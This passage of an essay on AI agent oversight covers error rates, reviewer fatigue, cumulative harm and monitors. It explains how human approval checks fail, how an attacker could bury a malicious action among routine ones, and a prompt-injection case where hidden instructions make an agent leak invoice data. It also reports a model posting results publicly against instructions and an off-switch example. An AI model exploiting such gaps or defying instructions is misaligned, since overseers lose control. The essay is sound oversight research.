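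Splitting a step into smaller ones improves these odds only if the small steps are reliable enough, or if someone can catch and correct a faulty one before it affects the rest. For example, if an agent replaces one large step that succeeds 96% of the time with four small ones, each must succeed about 99% of the time to match it without correction.

Astra's results fit this. In batches, it took 7.1 steps per task and scored 91.6%, which would correspond to an error rate of about 1.2% per step if every error were fatal. At the same error rate, 16.5 single-action steps would have brought the score down to about 82%. It stayed at 91.6%, so the error rate per step must have fallen to about 0.5%. Each step became safer by about enough to make up for the larger number of them. (The score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so these rates are rough.)

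Correcting errors as the agent works improves the result more. Suppose a program in the office task compares each figure in the spreadsheet with the invoice and catches 90% of errors, and the agent redoes each step where the program finds one. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of a correct result rises from 67% to 96%. Small steps make such checks easier to write, because one figure is easier to test than a finished report.

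### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes splitting and correction to an extreme. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got one move in a hundred wrong would probably fail within the first few hundred moves.

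MAKER makes a fresh call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call. No call includes the full history, so the total text the model processes grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

For each move, MAKER asks the model for several independent answers and counts them as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The accepted answer is then right with probability

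1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model makes one error in a thousand, a lead of one vote leaves the error rate at one in a thousand, a lead of two cuts it to about one in a million, and a lead of three to about one in a billion. Over a million moves, a lead of two would give a perfect run only about a third of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

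The cost of this method grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. Write *r* for (1 − p)/p, so that each extra vote of lead multiplies the error rate by about *r*. Over *s* moves, the expected number of errors is about s × r^k. To keep this number below a fixed limit, *k* has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of *s*. Each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of *k* takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If one call costs *c*, the whole task costs about

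c × s × k/(2p − 1),

which grows as s ln s. With one error in a thousand, going from a million moves to a billion requires a lead of four votes instead of three. The task becomes a thousand times longer, and each move costs only a third more. The votes for a move can also run at the same time, so the time taken grows only in proportion to *s*.

Small steps are essential to this result. If each call produced *m* moves, two answers would match only if they agreed on all *m*, and the cost would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. With an error rate of 1% per move, asking for 100 moves at a time would roughly double the cost of a million-move task, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

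The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well, partly because a few numbers describe the whole position. The strategy in the prompt also determines one correct move from each position, so MAKER can compare answers by checking whether they are identical. The researchers knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before starting. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether a model can follow a plan for a very long time, not whether it can devise one.

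Office work has few of these advantages. Two good emails may not share a sentence, so voting on them requires a judge that can recognise equivalent answers. Separate calls are also likely to repeat the same error. If an invoice is blurred, for example, every call may misread the same digit. Voting makes such errors worse. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

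Some errors repeated even in the puzzle. The model was wrong about one time in ten when its answer ran past about 700 tokens, and about one time in a thousand when it was shorter. MAKER therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers, so the first two votes on a move were less often both wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER is evidence for using small steps, but not for having a person approve each one. At 16 seconds per check, a person would need about 4,660 hours to approve the million moves, more than two years of full-time work. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow steps would also make agents easier to audit and contain, but they didn't test this.

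### Half-lives and time horizons

For most work, nobody knows the error rate of each step, so researchers measure how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, records how long each task takes a person and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which this curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Because task length is measured by how long a person takes, it doesn't depend on how many steps the agent divides the task into.

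The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−t/T),

where *T* is the 50% horizon, or half-life. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. If the model holds, an agent can work for only about a seventh of its half-life with 90% reliability, and about a seventieth with 99%. Ord took the good fit as a sign that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

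An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete the 10-minute office task 89% of the time. Over 40 steps, that is an error rate of about 0.3% per step, and the square-root rule would recommend a check about every 30 steps. With a half-life of 16 hours, the agent would succeed more than 99% of the time, and a single check at the end would suffice for ordinary mistakes. A longer horizon therefore weakens the case for frequent checks, at least for errors that only waste time. It is little help in deciding how often to check for rare errors that do serious harm.

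In 2026 Ord changed his mind. He concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Later analyses had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *s* sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the failure rate changes. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower value means that the failure rate falls over time. One analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

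*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that such curves can't show whether an agent becomes safer as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps in easy tasks and 10% in hard ones, and that half the tasks are of each kind. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. By the twenty-first step, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the average across the tasks still running is about 2.2%. The average falls by more than half even though the rate within each task never changes.

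Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by running the same agent on the same task many times. If agents do fail more often at the start, a person should check more often during the first few steps. If some tasks are harder throughout, checking early in every task is less useful than finding out which tasks are hard and checking those more often.

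## Whether people notice dangerous actions when they are asked often

In the office task, a person spends 16 seconds on each approval, which prevents harm only if they would stop a bad action when they saw it. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the harmful actions they are shown that they stop. Anthropic published an attempt to measure it in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

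Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

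| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode stopped 89.0% of the commands and let 116 through. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, so adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. Some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both people and software.

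Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Someone who approved every step of two office tasks in a row would pass 50 prompts before finishing the second.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. They may also not have cared, since the project was unfamiliar, they had nothing at stake, and deleting everything in a test environment might do no harm. Developers working on their own code could well do better. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

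The drop from 17% to 5% is less open to this objection, since every tester worked under the same conditions. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who approves without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers to begin with. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the groups or whether it chose the command's position at random.

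Anthropic was again testing its own product, on the kind of command the product is built to block. The company does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the software refused during the study, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that these testers seldom read what they approved, but weaker evidence of how people and software would compare on a real project.

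### Single requests and whole plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. If so, people pay more attention when each request covers more of the work, which would be another argument for asking less often.

The figures don't prove that people check less carefully when asked often, because plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do. Most single commands are routine, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users settle what they want when they review a plan, and they may reject one just to ask for changes.

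The size of a plan could even account for the whole difference. Suppose 3% of steps are objectionable, and a person rejects a plan if any step in it is. A plan of 16 steps then has a

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

chance of rejection. Someone who read each step with equal care in both settings would produce both of Anthropic's figures. Researchers could settle the question by planting the same dangerous step in plans and in single prompts, then comparing how often people stop it.

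People also seem to trust plans too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. After approving a sensible plan, a person may pay less attention to the agent's steps, which can depart from it.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If a person caught ordinary mistakes no better than the testers caught dangerous commands, the best interval between checks at a 1% error rate would fall from 16 steps to about 4 under the square-root rule. But four times as many requests might make the person even less attentive.

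Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, the capacity *C*, and then gets worse with each one. The chance of stopping a dangerous action at request number *n* is

d(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of stopping one then falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the agent in the office task asks about every step, the reviewer has a 70% chance of stopping a wrong email at step 40. In a second task at the same sitting, the email is the 80th request, so the chance is 20%. An agent that asked only about emails would get the reviewer's full attention both times.

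Turan applied the model to 125 proposed actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous. A language model scored each action for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. A dangerous action could therefore get through if the software didn't refer it or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
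|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending more actions to the human reviewer makes the system less safe. Dangerous actions get through 42% of the time when the reviewer is sent 64% of all actions, and 57% of the time when the reviewer is sent all of them.

This depends on the software being able to tell safe actions from dangerous ones, at least roughly. In the model, a harmless request does damage by using up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the software chose which actions to refer at random, it would let dangerous actions skip review as often as harmless ones. Referring everything would then be best, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations that assume a different form of fatigue.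 The ranking of approval rules changed with the assumptions, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the ones that mattered.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the software refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. If it refers 26%, the reviewer stays fully reliable until the attacker has added about 100.

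Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it, and he describes the result as a reason to study real people. The curve also assumes that reviewers never recover, even after a break. Its most doubtful assumption is that reviewers start out perfect, which Turan himself calls optimistic. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. For people like them, removing all fatigue would raise detection from 5% to about 17%, so most dangerous commands would still get through.

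### Warnings, surveys and code review

Researchers knew about this problem before there were AI agents. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to browser warnings about insecure websites, and cite earlier work in which users clicked through more than 90% of those warnings without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people paid little attention to the permissions that Android apps requested and often misunderstood them. Repeated warnings also cause *habituation*, meaning that people respond less to a warning as they keep seeing it. But the same literature shows that a warning's design changes how people respond, so a high click-through rate isn't inevitable.

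Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others about agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

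Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, the low rejection rate for ordinary requests matters less, because people are focusing their attention on the risky ones. Anthropic's study gives reason to doubt this, since its testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted a closer look. However, the testers were not the survey respondents, who were describing their own work.

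*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell between January and June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone.

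Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, but they had no measure of code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates that year, so the code may have improved and deserved more approvals. Comments mostly record problems, so reviewers who read just as carefully but found fewer problems would also write fewer comments. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' argument that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept commenting as much as before.

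### Experiments with people overseeing agents

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers know which actions are wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

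| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Person's time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, as an ideal filter would, and they still approved 46% of them. The group asked to approve every action allowed 40%, a difference that could be chance. People who set their own rules usually chose "ask me", and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. This figure is harder to interpret because Yan added people to this group later without random assignment, and their rules determined which requests they saw.

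Even so, these people blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked. Reviewers have more reason to keep looking when a bad request comes every few minutes than when there is only one in a whole session. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone much, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after 50. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

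In programming, people often rely on tests instead of reading the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and may treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

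Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when that guarantee fails. Each of 36 programmers used an agent to write six small functions. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence ratings would not have identified most of the bad reviews.

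Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no difference to the fix rate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

A better display may save time without improving detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve people at a large technology company judged whether an agent's answers were right, using this interface for half the answers and a conventional record of steps for the rest.

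With the new interface, people took 230 seconds instead of 271 to recognise a wrong answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a 7-point scale.

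With only twelve people, these differences are all imprecise. The rise in confidence is still plausible, because the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. In an earlier test of three designs, people found errors least often with the one that gave the most prominence to the agent's overall process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

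### Whether attention can be restored

Supporters of frequent approval can object that these studies tested bad prompts and untrained reviewers, and the objection has some merit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, so even an alert reviewer can't make an informed decision. But 80 of the reports involved users who had let the agent act without prompts, and better wording doesn't help when the prompts are off.

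Yan's prompts are a better guide to what clear wording can achieve because they stated the consequences plainly. People still approved at least 40% of the unrequested actions, but no group saw technical prompts for comparison, so the effect of the wording is unknown. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also make clear whether an action can be undone, but none of these studies tested that.

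Another suggestion is to rotate reviewers. Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, limiting how much agent-written code any one person reviews and having a second person inspect the work of reviewers who approve many changes in a row. Rotation could help with fatigue, but a new reviewer has to catch up on the task, which could raise the approval time in the office example to 46 minutes. Rotation also can't do better than a fresh reviewer, and fresh reviewers among Anthropic's testers managed about 17%.

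If two reviewers each independently stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would stop about 25%, but reviewing would take twice as much of people's time. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is unclear whether all the testers were careless most of the time or a careful minority noticed nearly everything. In the second case, finding the careful people would stop many more dangerous commands than rotating everyone.

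Planted test cases could identify them and also keep reviewers alert. The best evidence on alertness comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who also gave participants defects that made the supplied tests fail visibly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, a planted failure makes people look harder at the next task, but the effect is gone by the task after that. The 11 cases came from only six people. Each task also took minutes, so the effect could be quite different for a stream of short prompts.

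Telling people what they missed may have a longer effect. Halfway through the same study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since no group continued without feedback.

An organisation could use planted dangerous requests to measure how reliably its reviewers stop dangerous actions, even if the requests did not make reviewers more attentive. One planted request per office task would add about 16 seconds to each task. After 50 tasks, the organisation could easily tell a reviewer who stopped 45 of the planted actions from one who stopped 7, without waiting for a real dangerous action to get through.

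## Whether acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

Tests of reviewers plant actions that are dangerous by themselves, so a reviewer who stops nearly all of them may still miss *cumulative harm*, which comes from a combination of steps and isn't visible in any one of them. If approving each step can't prevent such harm, even a tireless reviewer could spend almost 11 minutes on the office task and still approve a harmful result.

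### When good steps make a good whole

Christiano gives the best argument that approving each step is enough. In the Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, he claims that if the overseer is coherent, steps they rate highly lead to overall behaviour they would approve of. He compares this to maximising a quantity by taking steps that each maximise it.

The claim is close to a theorem if the overseer rates actions by their expected consequences, as Christiano recommends. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let V(h) be how good the overseer expects the final result to be if the agent takes the highest-rated action from then on. The rating of an action *a* is then

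S(h, a) = E[V(h, a, o)],

where *o* is the observation that comes back. At the last step, the highest-rated action gives the best expected result. The ratings at the step before already take that into account, so the highest-rated action there is the best start to the final two steps. Working backwards in this way shows that 40 top-rated steps make up the best 40-step course available, as the overseer judges it.

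The argument holds only if the overseer knows the history *h* and can foresee each action's consequences. Christiano's hypothetical overseer has time to work these out, but a person with a 16-second prompt may have forgotten the history and can only guess at the consequences. Someone who clicks "allow" also judges only that an action is good enough, while the argument is about actions that are better than every alternative. A long series of actions that are each slightly worse than the best one can end far from the best result.

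Christiano made the claim about an agent's internal decisions, such as which calculation to perform, so it may not apply to actions such as sending emails or making payments. He also says that a system of approved parts may make decisions "too subtle" for the overseer to understand, which he considers an advantage because it lets the system be cleverer than the overseer. But an overseer who can't understand a decision can't confirm that it is acceptable, and has to trust that they judged every part correctly.

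### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer must know the agent's earlier steps to judge its next one. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the data the user had forbidden it to send.

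A reviewer who approved every earlier step could have seen the copying. But the user had restricted only what the auditor could receive, and copying rows between files on the same computer sends nothing to anyone.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier events. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, which is evident from the request itself.

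The office task could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent pastes the suppliers' bank details into the spreadsheet at step 12 and emails the spreadsheet at step 40. A person who approves every step answers 27 other prompts in between. Smaller steps would make each prompt easier to understand, but they would also put more prompts between pasting the details and emailing them.

Christiano's overseer would still stop the email, because sending it is plainly unacceptable to anyone who remembers step 12. Other cumulative harm doesn't end in a step that is plainly unacceptable, even to someone who remembers the earlier steps.

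### Small limits and large totals

If a rule permits up to *e* of harm per step, an agent can do up to *n* × *e* of harm over *n* steps without breaking the rule. For example, an agent that can spend $25 at a time without asking could spend $1,000 in 40 steps, even if a reviewer who remembered every earlier purchase would have called each one trivial.

Making the steps smaller doesn't help unless the limit per step shrinks too. If a developer divides each step into four and leaves the limit at $25, the agent can spend $4,000. The developer could instead choose a total *E* and divide it equally among the steps, but this requires knowing the number of steps in advance, and the agent usually decides that as it works. It's simpler for the software to keep a running total of what the agent has spent and stop it at *E*, however many steps that takes.

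Risks add up in a similar way. If each step has at most a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, a 40-step task has at most about a 4% chance. A person might reasonably accept a 0.1% risk 40 times without deciding whether a 4% risk is acceptable.

Harm can also grow faster than n × e. Deleting either of two backups does little harm as long as the other exists, but an agent that deletes both loses the data. A limit that judges each deletion as if it were the first would allow both.

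Some formal guarantees also permit the total to grow. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system in which several automated overseers score each action the agent might take. The system compares these scores with the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and adds up the differences to get a penalty Δ. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

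U − λΔ,

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action and λ sets how cautious it must be. After each step the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target loss rate and η controls how fast λ changes. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a good one. Adding up the changes over *T* steps gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT).

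If λ gets high enough, the agent always chooses the default. As long as the default is safe, λ then stops rising, so the last term shrinks towards zero or stays negative, and the average loss ends up no higher than about α. Overman and Bayati prove this without assuming anything about how situations arise. In their tests on coding tasks and games, the violation rates closely matched the targets.

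However, the guarantee limits only the average rate of bad outcomes per step. With a target of 5%, an agent can cause about 2 bad outcomes in 40 steps and about 200 in 4,000. That may be acceptable for clumsy edits but not for leaks of customer data. Someone who cares about the total has to lower the target as the agent does more work, or set a separate limit.

### Measuring side effects against doing nothing

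Researchers faced a related problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward *r* at each step, so that it receives

r − β × d(s, s′),

where *s* is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Much of the debate concerns which baseline to use.

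Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines for measuring side effects in small artificial worlds. The first was the state of the world at the start. With this baseline, the agent was penalised for changes that other people caused, so it took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The second was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had never acted.

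Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. The penalty then counts each change only once, and the agent has no reason to reverse its own work. But the simple form of this comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the penalty never counts the breakage.

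*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows how large this error can be. Its method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. In the paper's example, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only other goal is to stay on. If γ discounts later rewards, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) for that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. Comparing the action with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ used in most of the paper's experiments. The version of the agent that made only the one-step comparison failed the off-switch test for this reason.

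Both groups improve the comparison by predicting what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. This requires a model of the world and a forecast long enough to include delayed effects. Turner and colleagues looked ahead to the ninth step in their experiments, so an effect that appeared later would not have been penalized.

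Forecasts don't solve the whole problem. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. Once opened, the door is part of the baseline for every later step, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. A baseline fixed at the start would give it a reason to close the door, but might also give it a reason to undo the task. One proposal in the discussion is to reward the agent only while the task remains done, so that it would lose more reward than it gained by undoing the task.

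A human reviewer also has to choose what to compare an action with. A reviewer who compares each state with the previous one may never notice a gradual change. Comparing the result with the starting point shows the whole change, but the reviewer then has to separate what they asked for from what they didn't. Programmers do this when they review a pull request, and the work grows with the size of the change.

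### What reviewers did with the history in front of them

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the history. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks took up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

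The plain prompt showed a short description of the action. The second screen added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect. For the invoice task, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

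| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that it saved time is somewhat stronger, because the interval, from about 11 seconds faster to 0.1 seconds faster, excludes zero.

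The fall from 55.0% to 32.5% may overstate the value of seeing the history, because the log screen also added the user's instructions, which the first two screens didn't show. A person supervising their own agent would usually remember telling it to send only totals, so they might do better with a plain prompt than these volunteers did.

Missing history also can't explain all the mistakes. With the full log, people approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests where the request itself showed the problem, and 29 of 80 where they had to relate the request to earlier steps. With the summary, they approved 7 and 22. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. These groups are small and overlap, but the last result suggests that a one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others before reaching the recipient.

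Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which would be very unusual in normal work. Suppose only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the summary. Out of 1,000 requests, they would stop 7 or 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

The plain prompt's median of 16.3 seconds nearly matches the 16 seconds assumed for each approval in the office task. If the person read a consequence summary at each of the 40 steps, approvals would take 22 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. Using the summary only for the email at step 40 would take about 17 seconds longer than a plain prompt.

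### Approving the plan

A person can also look for cumulative harm by reviewing a plan before approving the work. In a ten-line plan, "include the suppliers' bank details" and "email the spreadsheet" might appear on neighbouring lines instead of 27 prompts apart. A plan to make 40 purchases of $25 each can show the $1,000 total. If reading a line takes as long as reading a step, approving the ten-line plan takes about 40 seconds. People also reject plans far more often than single commands.

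But approving a plan in advance would not have prevented the invoice leak. The plan would have been to read the invoices, calculate the totals and send a report to the auditor, which is what the user wanted. The agent departed from that plan only after reading the vendor's note, and the user would already have approved the plan by then.

A plan also leaves out the details where many errors occur. One line such as "copy the invoice totals" might cover a dozen steps, and the agent could misread a figure in any of them. A plan detailed enough to list every field and figure would take about as long to check as the work itself, and the agent usually couldn't write it without first opening the invoices.

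Even a detail that seems settled can change later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test on a public benchmark, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub. A plan containing the line "post the results" would have covered posting to either place. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

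OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow the user's wishes for longer. A model is therefore most likely to break the user's initial restrictions late in a long task, when the most time has passed since the reviewer approved the plan. Showing the original restriction beside the final request, as two of the screens in Hossain and colleagues' study did, at least reminds the reviewer of it.

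### Monitors that remember earlier steps

Software can record every step of a long task if it is designed to. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the calls an agent makes, rather than relying on the agent's own account, and tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of every file the agent used to make it. Zhu and Cai similarly advise checking the observed state of the world instead of asking a model whether it succeeded.

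Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. To do this, it has to consider how the agent made a file as well as where the file came from. The summary totals also come from the raw invoice rows, so a monitor that blocked everything derived from those rows would block the report the user asked for.

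In tests on prepared cases, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations (86.2%). When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of earlier events, it detected 16 (20.0%). They designed these cases to require memory, and the 80 are variations on 16 templates, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The large drop still shows that a monitor that considers only the current step can do little about this kind of harm.

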